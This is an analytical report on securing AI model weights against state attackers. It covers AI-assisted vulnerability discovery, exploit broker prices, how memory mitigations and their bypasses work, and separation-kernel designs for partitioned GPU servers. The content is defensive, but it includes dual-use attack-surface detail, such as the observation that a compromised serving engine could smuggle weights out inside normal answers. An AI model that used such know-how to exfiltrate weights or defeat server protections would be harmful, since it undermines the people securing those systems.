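Lifetimes measured up to 2016 reflect a period when people searched for flaws with the help of simple automatic tools. Since then, Google has built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, has run the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the AI company Anthropic dated 22 May, gives detailed counts for a more recent effort. Anthropic had given about 50 organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything similar.

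In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in Firefox 148.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table tracks those 6,202.

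| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They rejected only about one report in ten, but lowered the severity of many others. Some of the 530 reports went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so the last two rows are not a strict subset of the rows above them. The number of patches was low partly because the usual 90 days for preparing a fix had barely begun. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The later post *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how Anthropic is gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed.

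These figures come from a company describing its own product, and most of the flaws behind them were still secret when it published them. One flaw it did name was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices and well regarded for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. If well-reviewed code still held such a flaw, less carefully reviewed code probably holds more. The update gives no separate figures for the Linux kernel, GPU drivers or GPU firmware, which would be the most relevant to the safety of model weights.

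Finding flaws is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. The same kind of model can therefore help find flaws and combine them into an intrusion.

### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

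One reason for hope is that any fixed body of code contains a finite number of flaws. A defender with a capable model can search all of it, repeat the search whenever a better model appears, and check each change before release. Ablon and Bogart made the same point about abandoned software, where every repair permanently lowers the number of flaws because nobody adds new code. They also recount an older dispute over whether flaws are plentiful, as Schneier believed, or sparse enough for the US government to buy them all, as the security expert Dan Geer proposed. Easy searching matters most if Geer was right, but it could help even if Schneier was, provided repairs are easy too.

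Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of which a state may have been holding. But versions 148 and 150 are only two releases apart, so most of those vulnerabilities were probably already there when the earlier model searched. If a search finds nothing more, the model may only have reached its limits, and an attacker with a better model or method could find vulnerabilities it missed.

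Critics of the hopeful argument also point to the time between discovery and repair. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and BUSBY's developers usually needed only weeks to turn a known flaw into an exploit. AI shortens exploit development further. An isolated cluster gets patches later than most systems because staff have to bring each update across the boundary and check that it is safe. If makers publish ten usable flaws a year in the cluster's software and each fix takes 30 days to arrive, an average of 0.8 publicly known flaws are open at any moment. If AI raises the number published to 100 a year, the average rises to eight, and an attacker can exploit those flaws without a stockpile.

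AI also helps states refill their stockpiles. A state that finds seven exploits a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, holds about 50. If AI let it find ten times as many but cut their average life to one year, it would hold about 70. A tenfold increase is plausible, since several Glasswing partners reported gains at least that large in finding bugs for defense. The state's higher discovery rate would last until its targets ran short of flaws.

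Whether zero-days run short depends on how much code there is and how fast it changes. Once the old flaws are gone, the average number present equals the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years each one survives. That time includes finding the flaw, writing the patch and installing it. The table uses the earlier illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines. This is within the range of zero to 3.3 reported vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines that Ablon and Bogart cite for the operating system OpenBSD, though reported and usable flaws are not the same thing. The first row uses the kernel's current growth rate, and the second assumes that a server runs a tenth of the new code.

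| Code | New lines a year | New usable flaws a year | Chance of none present if each survives a year | The same, if each survives a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Linux kernel | 2,400,000 | 24 | practically zero | 14% |
| The tenth that a server runs | 240,000 | 2.4 | 9% | 82% |
| 100,000 lines, a tenth replaced yearly | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 lines, a tenth replaced yearly | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |

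To have a 90 per cent chance that the running part of the kernel contains no usable flaw, defenders would have to find every flaw and install its fix within about two weeks. For the 100,000-line system, they could take a year over each flaw and have the same chance. Growth in the code therefore matters as much as its size, and a company that pulls every new release of a busy project into its cluster loses much of the potential benefit of AI bug-finding.

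The table assumes that defenders eventually find every flaw. At this density, four million lines of running kernel would start with 40 usable flaws. If defenders' tools permanently miss one in ten, four would remain on average, and the chance of having none falls to 2 per cent. At the same miss rate, 10,000 lines would keep an expected 0.01 flaws. More searching with the same tools would not find the missed flaws, but proofs written with AI help could close the gap for small components, and AI-made rewrites in safer languages could lower the density of flaws in larger ones.

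A company can slow the arrival of new flaws by freezing its cluster's software and accepting only security fixes. It then goes without new features and support for new hardware, and someone has to backport each fix to the frozen version. The company can do that work itself for open-source code. For NVIDIA's closed libraries and GPU firmware, it has to rely on NVIDIA to search the source code for flaws and to release fixes separately from other changes.

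## Do exploit mitigations cost a state enough to deter it?

Engineers can also use exploit mitigations, which leave flaws in place but make them harder to exploit, including flaws nobody has found yet. Most mitigations target memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Two common forms are the buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and the use-after-free, where it keeps using a block it has already released. The Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver and the core of most machine learning libraries consist mainly of code in C and C++, which allow both errors.

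### What each mitigation blocks

Non-executable memory came into wide use about twenty years ago. It stops the processor from running instructions in memory marked as data, so an attacker who writes code into a buffer can't run it. The attacker can still chain together fragments of code already in the program, a technique called return-oriented programming.

Address randomization hides those fragments by loading a program, or the kernel itself, at a position that changes with every start. But the program or kernel moves as one block, so a single leaked address usually reveals the rest. Google's kernelCTF program pays researchers for working exploits of the Linux kernel, with a $10,000 bonus for reliable ones. An exploit doesn't qualify for the bonus if Google has to supply the kernel's address.

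Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump. When the program reads the address of its next function from memory, an added check confirms that the destination is a kind the compiler allowed there. A shadow stack, a protected second copy of return addresses, protects function returns. Neither stops an attacker who changes only other data, such as the field that records whether a user is an administrator. *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025), a conference talk, presents a data-only exploit that worked on major Linux distributions.

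Pointer authentication protects stored addresses. The processor attaches a short cryptographic signature to an address and checks it before use, so an attacker who overwrites the address must also forge the signature. Data without a signature stays unprotected. Apple introduced the feature in its phones in 2018 and acknowledged a weakness in the original version in a September 2025 post, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. Processors run some instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program needs them, and small timing differences could reveal the valid signature.

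Memory tagging checks ordinary reads and writes as well. Under Arm's 2019 specification, the allocator gives each block of memory a secret four-bit tag, and the hardware blocks any access through a pointer that carries a different tag. A stray access to an unrelated block therefore has about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding. An overflow into the next block always fails if the allocator gives neighboring blocks different tags. The 2019 version did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Researchers have also used speculative execution to recover tags on Google's Pixel phones.

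Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17, combines three defenses. Its allocators keep objects of different types in separate pages of memory, a stricter form of memory tagging separates blocks of the same type, and other measures keep the tags secret. It does not stop an overflow that stays inside a single block, though Apple considers such flaws extremely rare.

Sandboxing limits which files, devices and system calls a program can use, on the assumption that an attacker has already taken over the program. The kernel enforces these limits, so a flaw in any kernel function that the sandbox has to allow can defeat them. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Bug bedroht Chrome und Android* describes such a flaw, Bad Epoll, in the code that Linux programs use to wait for input. An attacker can reach it from inside the Chrome browser's sandbox, where most other kernel flaws are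 useless, and administrators can't simply switch the function off.

Among these defenses, non-executable memory, shadow stacks and sandbox rules are deterministic. They block a forbidden action every time, so the attacker has to find one that the rules permit. Address randomization, pointer signatures and most tag checks are probabilistic. They depend on a secret that the attacker can leak, or guess with time for enough attempts. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) proposed CHERI, a deterministic alternative to tags in which the hardware replaces ordinary pointers with unforgeable ones that carry their own access limits. Mainstream server processors still don't offer it.

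### What brokers offer

Brokers buy zero-day exploits and sell them to governments, and some publish what they will pay. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the broker Zerodium had just tripled what it paid for iPhone exploits. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (CERT-EU, 2019) covers a later Zerodium price list, and *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) covers the broker Operation Zero. *Edge Under Siege* (TrendAI) reproduces the early 2026 price list of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

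| Date | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone, full access | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone, full access | $1.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, full chain that survives a restart | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone, full chain with no action by the user | $7 million |
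| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | Escape from a VMware or Hyper-V virtual machine | $500,000 |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | Ordinary user to administrator on Linux | $100,000 |

Prices for phone exploits have risen at least fourfold in ten years, while phone makers kept adding mitigations. But the prices are only loosely related to the mitigations. Zerodium cut its price for an iPhone exploit by $500,000 in 2019, the year after Apple introduced pointer authentication. Prices also depend on demand, and many governments want to read the phones of particular people.

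Advertised prices also don't show what brokers pay. Operation Zero's offers started at $200,000, though only the top of the range attracted headlines. Its head told TechCrunch, according to Cyber Security News, that the offers might be temporary and that prices depend heavily on what is available. Buyers pay extra for secrecy. TrendAI, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contests, puts brokers' prices for full phone exploit chains at 20 to 40 times the contest prizes, because contest organizers pass the flaws to the makers for repair. Since both prices are for similar work, the broker's price reflects the value of secrecy more than the cost of finding the flaws.

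Court records provide rare price data from a real sale. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools arm of the American defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* puts his contracts at $4 million, or $500,000 per component. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to Security Affairs' *Former U.S. Defense contractor executive sentenced for selling zero-day exploits*. If he received that amount, the average was about $160,000 per component. He was selling components rather than whole exploit chains, and he had a weak bargaining position because they were stolen. The Hacker News (2026) reports an estimated loss to L3Harris of $35 million, or over $4 million per component, which may be closer to what the tools were worth to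 their maker.

### What a Linux exploit costs

The evidence on Linux is better, because Google pays for exploits that work on its own test machines and publishes the results. *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (Vela, 2022) announced rewards of up to $91,337, which Google had raised because it had to meet researchers' expectations to get their attention. The maximum later rose to $133,337. By mid-2026, researchers had exploited about 130 flaws through the program. Few earned the maximum, but even if all had, the total would be about $17 million, less than 2 per cent of an OC5 budget.

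Google also tests mitigations this way. Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations* quotes the company's estimate that its new defenses would hinder nine of ten recent flaws and ten of 13 exploits. *An RbTree Family Drama* nevertheless describes an exploit adapted to the hardened kernel and reports a bounty of $82,000. The mitigations evidently added work but did not put the exploit out of a small team's reach.

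Bad Epoll, a Linux kernel flaw, shows that a narrow timing window can give little protection. Exploiting it requires two operations to collide within a window of about six instructions, yet its discoverers claim a success rate of around 99 per cent. They received $92,337, according to *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026). A single change in 2023 introduced this flaw and one other into about 2,500 lines of code. Anthropic's Mythos model found the other flaw but missed this one, and the kernel developers' first fix didn't fully work.

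The supply of exploits seems to exceed demand. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that 11 entrants queued for three prizes, the largest $70,000, at a 2026 contest for exploits that gain administrator access on Linux. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security firm STAR Labs on his first Linux kernel project, drew eighth place in the queue and never got to demonstrate his exploit. He had used AI to find the flaw and to cut the time needed to trigger it from over 15 minutes to about five seconds. The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit succeeded in all ten of his test runs, though nobody has independently reproduced this.

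An attacker may not need a zero-day for this step. In *OtterRoot*, Pinto describes watching the kernel's public code changes for security fixes and exploiting a flaw before users had installed its fix. He says this came close to having a zero-day.

### The bill against a state's budget

At Operation Zero's highest price, an exploit chain would cost 2 per cent of an OC5 operation's $1 billion budget, and a tenth to a quarter as much as training the models that RAND used as examples. The price alone would therefore do little to deter a state.

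The software around a GPU server is far cheaper to attack than a phone. On Crowdfense's list, an exploit for a company firewall costs up to $100,000, one for common web server software $500,000, a Linux privilege exploit $100,000 and a virtual machine escape $500,000. Together they come to $1.2 million, though the published lists include no prices for exploits of GPU drivers, GPU firmware or serving engines. If mitigations made each of the four ten times as expensive, they would cost $12 million, which is more than the entire $10 million budget of an OC4 operation but only 1.2 per cent of an OC5 budget.

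Exploit prices would begin to matter to a state if a system had many barriers and each cost as much to break as the top offer for an iPhone exploit, $20 million. Exploits for eight such barriers would cost $160 million, or $640 million with three spares for each, which is most of the OC5 budget. No published price for an exploit against any layer of an ordinary Linux server comes close to $20 million.

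### Time, failed attempts and alarms

A large budget doesn't remove every obstacle, because some exploits must match their target exactly. Lee's exploit has to be rebuilt for each kernel package, so an attacker needs to know which version a cluster runs and have a copy to test on. A state can buy the same servers and GPUs, and may learn the versions from an insider, but a company that changes its builds often can force the state to repeat the work.

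Failed attempts matter more because they can expose the attack. On a phone with Apple's memory tagging, a wrong tag stops the program and leaves a record. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders notice a failed attempt with probability *q* and then shut the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of getting in before being shut out is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The table uses the reported success rate of Bad Epoll, the 70 per cent that Google has required of exploits against its hardened kernel, and a blind guess at a four-bit tag.

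| Chance that one attempt works | Defenders notice 1% of failures | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 70% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% | 70% |
| 1 in 16 | 87% | 40% | 12% | 6% |

A probabilistic mitigation gives strong protection if somebody investigates every crash on the machine, but little if nobody does. Adding barriers increases the protection. If each attempt works 70 per cent of the time and one failure ends the operation, an attacker has a 24 per cent chance of getting through four barriers and a 6 per cent chance of getting through eight. With exploits that work 99 per cent of the time, those chances rise to 96 and 92 per cent. A state with a large stock can choose its most reliable exploits, which brings its chances closer to the 99 per cent case.

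A state also risks losing an exploit chain when it uses one, because a victim who detects and captures the chain can pass it to the vendors for patching, and the state then loses it for every other target. This risk deters a state from using an expensive exploit on a minor target, but deters it much less when the target is among its highest priorities.

### Which protections a GPU server has

A Linux host has non-executable memory and address randomization, and its administrators can sandbox programs. Recent Intel and AMD processors also support shadow stacks. But these processors, which most GPU servers use, lack pointer authentication and so far have no equivalent to Apple's memory tagging. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) covers a recent use-after-free in the kernel's networking code. Anthropic says it exploited the flaw to run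 commands as administrator on servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. The exploit doesn't require existing access to the machine, so an attacker could use it to break in.

At least six of the nine documented flaws in machine learning software and NVIDIA's driver listed earlier were logic errors, such as running instructions hidden in a data file, and didn't corrupt memory. Address randomization and tagging do nothing against such flaws. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes two such flaws in the Linux kernel from May 2026, Dirty Frag and Copy Fail 2, that let an ordinary user become administrator. Exploits for them have a high success rate and don't crash the kernel when they fail, so a defender watching for crashes wouldn't detect the attempts.

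A device driver can also give programs the access that mitigations are supposed to prevent. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Google's Project Zero team found that the driver for a video chip in the Pixel 10 phone gave ordinary programs direct write access to kernel memory. The phone had newer hardware protections against memory corruption, but an attacker with that access does not need to forge a pointer or guess a tag. GPU drivers do similar work, constantly mapping memory for programs and devices to share.

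GPUs lack basic memory protections that CPUs have had for years. In a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Yanan Guo, Zhenkai Zhang and Jun Yang showed that buffer overflows in GPU programs can therefore let an attacker inject code or reuse existing code. An attacker who takes over such a program in a serving engine can read the model's weights, but the program must have an overflow that a request can trigger. Most of a language model's matrix arithmetic runs on arrays whose sizes the engine controls, so code that decodes images or audio from users is probably more exposed.

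There is little public evidence about exploit mitigations inside NVIDIA's GPU firmware. Mitigations in the host's kernel don't protect the firmware, and security software on the host can't monitor most of what happens there. A company can't count the firmware as a hardened barrier without evidence from NVIDIA.

### Can stacked mitigations defeat a state?

For the software on today's GPU servers, the evidence suggests that mitigations make exploits too expensive for weaker attackers but only delay a top-priority operation. Mitigations don't exclude all weaker attackers, because an intern with AI tools could produce a Linux exploit.

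Apple's tests are the best support for the claim that stacked mitigations and detection make even a state's attempt unreliable. Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025 and tried to rebuild earlier spyware chains on the new system, including six that Apple charts in its post. It couldn't restore any of them, even by swapping in new flaws, because the defenses blocked so many steps that the remaining ones weren't enough for an attack. These chains come from companies that sell to governments, so they are a fair sample of serious opponents. But Apple was testing its own product, mostly against attacks that predated it.

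Outsiders broke one part of the design within eight months. Calif, a small security company, found two flaws in the macOS kernel with help from Mythos Preview and had a working exploit six days later, on 1 May 2026, on a Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. The exploit changes only data and gives an ordinary user administrator access. Calif is withholding the details until Apple has fixed the flaws, so others can't yet check how reliable the exploit is. It starts from an account on the machine, whereas a phone spyware chain must first get in from outside. The result doesn't refute Apple's claim about whole chains, but it shows that a few experts can break one barrier of this quality in about a week.

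A GPU server has weaker mitigations than the Mac that Calif attacked, but it could have stronger detection. A server that runs one fixed program should almost never crash, so its owner can treat every crash as an attack, stop the machine and investigate before restarting it. A research cluster can't work this way, because experimental code crashes every day. To avoid detection on the fixed server, a state would look for logic errors that it could exploit on the first try without causing a crash. It would have fewer places to look if the server ran less code.

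## What do separation kernels in defence systems teach about hosting AI?

A company can keep most of a server's software away from the weights by splitting the server into partitions and giving the weights to as few of them as possible. Military engineers have divided computers this way for more than forty years to keep data of different classifications apart. They use a separation kernel, a minimal kernel that only enforces the partitions.

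### One machine that behaves like several

Around 1980, designers of secure military computers usually built one security rule into the kernel and applied it to the whole machine. The common rule let information flow up to a higher classification but never down. But useful systems kept needing exceptions. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages in both directions between a highly classified system and a less classified one. A human officer approved each downward message, but the kernel still forbade the transfer, so the designers added "trusted processes" that were allowed to break the rule. Verifying those processes took far more work than planned.

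Rushby began instead with separate computers. Suppose each user has a private machine whose only connection is a cable to a shared file server. Nobody has to verify the private machines, because they aren't connected to each other. Only the file server could leak one user's files to another, and it runs a single program with a well-defined job.

Rushby's other main example is an encryption box between a computer and a network. A "red" component handles the computer's unencrypted data, a "black" component handles the network, and an encryption device sits between them. The two components also have to exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a second cable bypasses the encryption device. The red software is too large to verify and could leak data over this bypass. Rushby therefore puts a small program, the censor, on the bypass to check that everything passing through looks like a legitimate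 header. The censor is then the only software whose failure could expose the data.

A separation kernel lets all these boxes share one processor. It must give each partition an environment that its software can't distinguish from a private machine connected to the others by known wires. The kernel contains no classification rules, so it needs no exceptions to them. A few guards, such as the censor, enforce those rules without special privileges.

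Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data, because it did so little. It ran a fixed set of small programs, each in a permanent area of memory, and each program kept the processor until it yielded. Every device belonged permanently to one partition. The designers banned DMA because a device that reads and writes memory on its own bypasses the hardware that keeps the partitions apart.

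Rushby also showed how to prove that such a kernel works. His method cuts the permitted channels and then proves that none remain, which is easier than proving directly that only the permitted ones exist. If partitions A and B communicate through a shared object X, the prover gives A its own copy, X1, and B another, X2. If A and B are now isolated, X was the only channel between them.

He defines isolation exactly. Let RED(*s*) be everything visible to the red partition when the whole machine is in state *s*, and BLACK(*s*) the same for the black partition. If an operation on behalf of red takes the machine from state *s* to state *t*, then RED(*t*) must be the state a private red machine would have reached from RED(*s*), and BLACK(*t*) must equal BLACK(*s*). Four further conditions extend this to devices, their outputs and the choice of the next operation.

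### Multiple independent levels of security

Defense engineers later developed Rushby's idea into a design method called multiple independent levels of security, or MILS. The designer first draws the system as boxes joined by arrows, as if each box were a separate machine, and decides which boxes must be trusted to do what. The designer then chooses how to run the boxes on shared hardware, usually with a separation kernel. Evaluators can examine each trusted box and the separation mechanism independently, and their findings on one remain valid when another changes.

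This works only if the separator has four properties, which engineers abbreviate as NEAT. The last column gives an example of how a GPU server could violate each one.

| Property | Meaning | Violation on a GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Non-bypassable | No path between partitions avoids the separator | A network card writes straight into another partition's memory |
| Evaluatable | The separator is small and simple enough for people to examine completely | The host relies on millions of lines of running Linux kernel |
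| Always invoked | The separator checks every access | A program swaps a file between the check and its use |
| Tamper-proof | No partition can alter the separator or its list of flows | A container with administrator rights changes the host's settings |

### The certification record

In 2003, the NSA began work on a standard for separation kernels. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the four years they spent writing it. The Information Assurance Directorate published the standard in 2007 as the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. A protection profile is a template of requirements for one type of product under the Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation, with seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. According to the *Validation Report Separation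 Kernel Protection Profile 1.03*, this one was meant for mission-critical embedded systems, the computers inside equipment such as aircraft.

Under the profile, a kernel reads a configuration file as it starts, which lists the partitions, their resources and the permitted flows. In the original draft, a program *s* could use a resource *r* in mode *m* (reading or writing) only if two lists agreed:

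allowed(*s*, *r*, *m*) = (*s*, *r*, *m*) is in the program list, and (partition of *s*, partition of *r*, *m*) is in the partition list.

The program list could be long, but a security officer could read the short partition list and know the limits on what any program could do. The final version is less strict and allows a system to apply only one of the two policies. The configuration remains a weak point because people outside the evaluated product have to make sure it is right, and even a perfect kernel will enforce a list that lets the wrong partition read the weights.

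INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from the American company Green Hills Software, received the first certificate under the profile in September 2008. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second, at level EAL6+, in March 2011. The certificate covered a narrow target, as the record in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists one specific build.

The NSA retired the profile later that year. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with keeping evaluations current, scaling, and cost and complexity on "complex commodity platforms", a phrase that also fits a GPU server. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still considered separation kernels a sound design. The agency stopped certifying operating systems on their own because it wanted evidence about the whole system in which a kernel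 runs.

The NSA (2009) guidance for engineers who build on separation kernels covers several scenarios, including one where a good kernel was not enough. The agency concluded that no reasonable guidance could counter the threat in that scenario and that the engineers should redesign the system.

In the Aviation Today article, a spokesman for SYSGO, a German competitor, said that nobody had maintained the US certificates in the nine years since. Any flaws found in that time would remain in the certified versions. Green Hills' marketing director agreed that this was technically correct but called it irrelevant, because the company updates the product for its customers. He added that the public CVE catalogue listed no flaws in it. Both men had a commercial interest, and an empty CVE record is weak evidence about a state's stockpile of exploits, because few outsiders can study a closed product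 for military aircraft. Separation kernels nevertheless stayed in use. Green Hills lists the F-35 fighter among the aircraft that carry its system, and the European project certMILS's *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* is a later template for the same type of product.

### What separation costs

High assurance is expensive. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line to design, write and certify a system at EAL6. Potts and colleagues were promoting a cheaper method, so they had a reason to choose a high figure. At that rate, a separator of 10,000 lines would cost $10 million, and the 935,000 lines of NVIDIA's open driver would cost $935 million, close to the whole budget of an OC5 operation. The research contractor Galois, on its *Separation Kernel* page, calls both the unit cost of separation kernels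 and the cost of writing applications for them "prohibitive".

The processor time is less of a problem. In a system built from isolated programs, one program calls another by sending a message through the kernel. With L4, a fast family of small kernels, the round trip takes 500 to 800 processor cycles. At 3 billion cycles a second, 100,000 round trips a second would occupy under 3 per cent of one core. Moving bulk data is harder. The British kernel could do without DMA because special hardware made up for the lost speed, but a GPU fetches weights and inputs from main memory by DMA, and copying hundreds of gigabytes through the processor would be far slower.

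Customers also have to accept hardware and software that lag behind the market. *NetTop 8 Years Later* describes how a US government program begun in 1981 produced many high-assurance computers. In the 1990s, buyers turned to cheap Windows workstations and the internet, even in the national security community. AI companies face a similar temptation, since their researchers want the newest GPUs and whichever version of PyTorch supports them.

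### Would a small kernel have stopped real flaws?

Until 2018, claims that small kernels improve security rested mostly on argument. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) tested the benefit of microkernels, which are close relatives of separation kernels, against past flaws in Linux. A microkernel manages memory and passes messages, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary isolated programs. The L4 family of microkernels grew only from about 6,000 lines of code to 9,000 in 20 years.

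The researchers examined all 115 Linux kernel flaws that the CVE catalogue rated critical as of late 2017. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have done on a hypothetical microkernel-based operating system with all of Linux's functions. The attacker's target was a hypothetical bug-free program that needed the network, stored files and a display. Two researchers rated every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information to rate.

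| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| The program is unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| The program is unaffected if the microkernel is also formally verified, as seL4 is | 12 | 11% |
| The program only loses a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data through one service | 43 | 38% |
| The design makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

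The design would have eliminated 40 per cent of the flaws and left only 4 per cent critical. Biggs and colleagues estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

Confidentiality matters most for model weights, and the paper rates each flaw, so the flaws that threaten confidentiality can be counted separately. Of the 43 flaws in the fourth row, 27 threaten the integrity or availability of data but not its confidentiality. The other 16, or 14 per cent of the sample, would still let an attacker read the program's data through a compromised service. The five flaws that the design doesn't affect also remain.

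A GPU server could not expect a result this good, because the study assumes that the program encrypts its data before handing it to any service. A compromised file system would then hold only ciphertext. Many of the 27 flaws are probably in display software, and the researchers count these flaws as harmful because a false display can trick the user. A display driver doesn't normally hold a program's secrets, but on an AI server the graphics hardware holds the weights in plaintext, so a similar flaw in the GPU driver would expose them.

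The ratings are also judgements about a system that nobody has built. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the study assumes that formal verification removes every flaw in the kernel. Some ratings are debatable or inconsistent. For example, the text rates one file system flaw as a threat to availability only, but the list of results also marks it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. The sample is lopsided too, since 74 of the 115 flaws have CVE numbers from 2016 or 2017. Above all, it consists of flaws found in Linux, whereas an attacker would search for flaws in the new system, including its message handling and the services that replaced Linux's. The study is good evidence that partitions limit the damage from flaws in drivers and services, but weak evidence on how often a state would still get through.

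### An AI host built from partitions

Rushby's method could be applied to a server that runs one model by using a separation kernel to control the processor and an IOMMU to confine each device to the memory of the partition that owns it. Both techniques exist on ordinary servers. Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes running device drivers in their own virtual machines and warns that isolation also requires control over DMA.

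| Partition | Job | Receives from | Sends to | Sees plaintext weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Connects to the outside; fetches encrypted weight files | Outside, guard, monitoring | Outside, guard, storage decryption | No |
| Guard | Checks requests and limits answers | Network, serving engine | Network, serving engine | No |
| Storage decryption | Checks signatures and decrypts the weight files | Network | GPU driver, monitoring | Yes, while loading |
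| GPU driver | Controls the GPU and loads the weights | Storage decryption, serving engine | Serving engine, monitoring | Yes |
| Serving engine | Groups requests and launches GPU programs | Guard, GPU driver | Guard, GPU driver, monitoring | Yes, in effect |
| Monitoring | Collects crash reports and load figures as fixed-size numbers | Storage decryption, GPU driver, serving engine | Network | No |

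Anyone who controls the serving engine can read the model's weights, even if the decrypted files go straight to the GPU driver and never enter the engine's own memory. The engine controls which GPU programs run, and a GPU program can copy weights into the space reserved for answers.

The US profile gives a test for which programs need trust. The designer picks a set of flows with no loops, and any program that sends data against that order has to be trusted. On the AI host, requests travel inward from the network to the engine and answers travel back out. The guard has to be trusted because it carries answers from partitions that see the weights to one that doesn't. Monitoring needs the same scrutiny, because a free-form error message could carry weights as easily as an answer could.

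An attacker who takes over the network partition gets only encrypted files, the text of requests and answers, and the monitoring figures. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the separation kernel, the guard or the decryption code, or a request that passes the guard and exploits the engine. If the separation kernel, guard and decryption code total 20,000 lines, they have an 18 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw at the illustrative flaw density used earlier. The running kernel of an ordinary server is almost certain to contain one.

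### The partition that holds the secret

An AI host differs most from a defence system in the remaining route, through the engine. Defence partitions are usually small, and their contents and connections rarely change. In the AI host, the partitions with lasting access to the weights are by far the largest. NVIDIA's Linux driver needs a Linux kernel, even if it is stripped down, and the engine brings in PyTorch, CUDA and the GPU libraries.

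Separating the driver from the engine also protects the weights less than it seems to, because an attacker who controls either partition can get them. The split could still keep an attacker who has taken over the engine from controlling the hardware through the driver.

Under MILS, updating the engine does not invalidate the evaluation of the kernel or the guard, so frequent updates are less of a problem than they may seem. But new features can require new flows. If the engine starts to accept images, the guard must either check image files, which takes much more code than checking text, or pass them to the engine unexamined.

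Potts and colleagues describe a phone that divides the work as defense designs usually do. Android runs in large partitions that need little trust. The valuable function, encrypting stored files and network traffic, runs in small partitions, as do the device drivers, so an attacker who takes over Android can't switch off the encryption.

Rushby's encryption box is a closer precedent for AI, because its red component is too large to verify and full of secrets. Rushby accepts that the component may be hostile and restricts what can leave it. That works because only headers have to leave unencrypted, and headers have a rigid form that a simple censor can check. An AI host, however, has to send its users free text. An attacker who controls the engine can encode weights as ordinary-looking sentences, and no simple program can reliably distinguish them from real answers.

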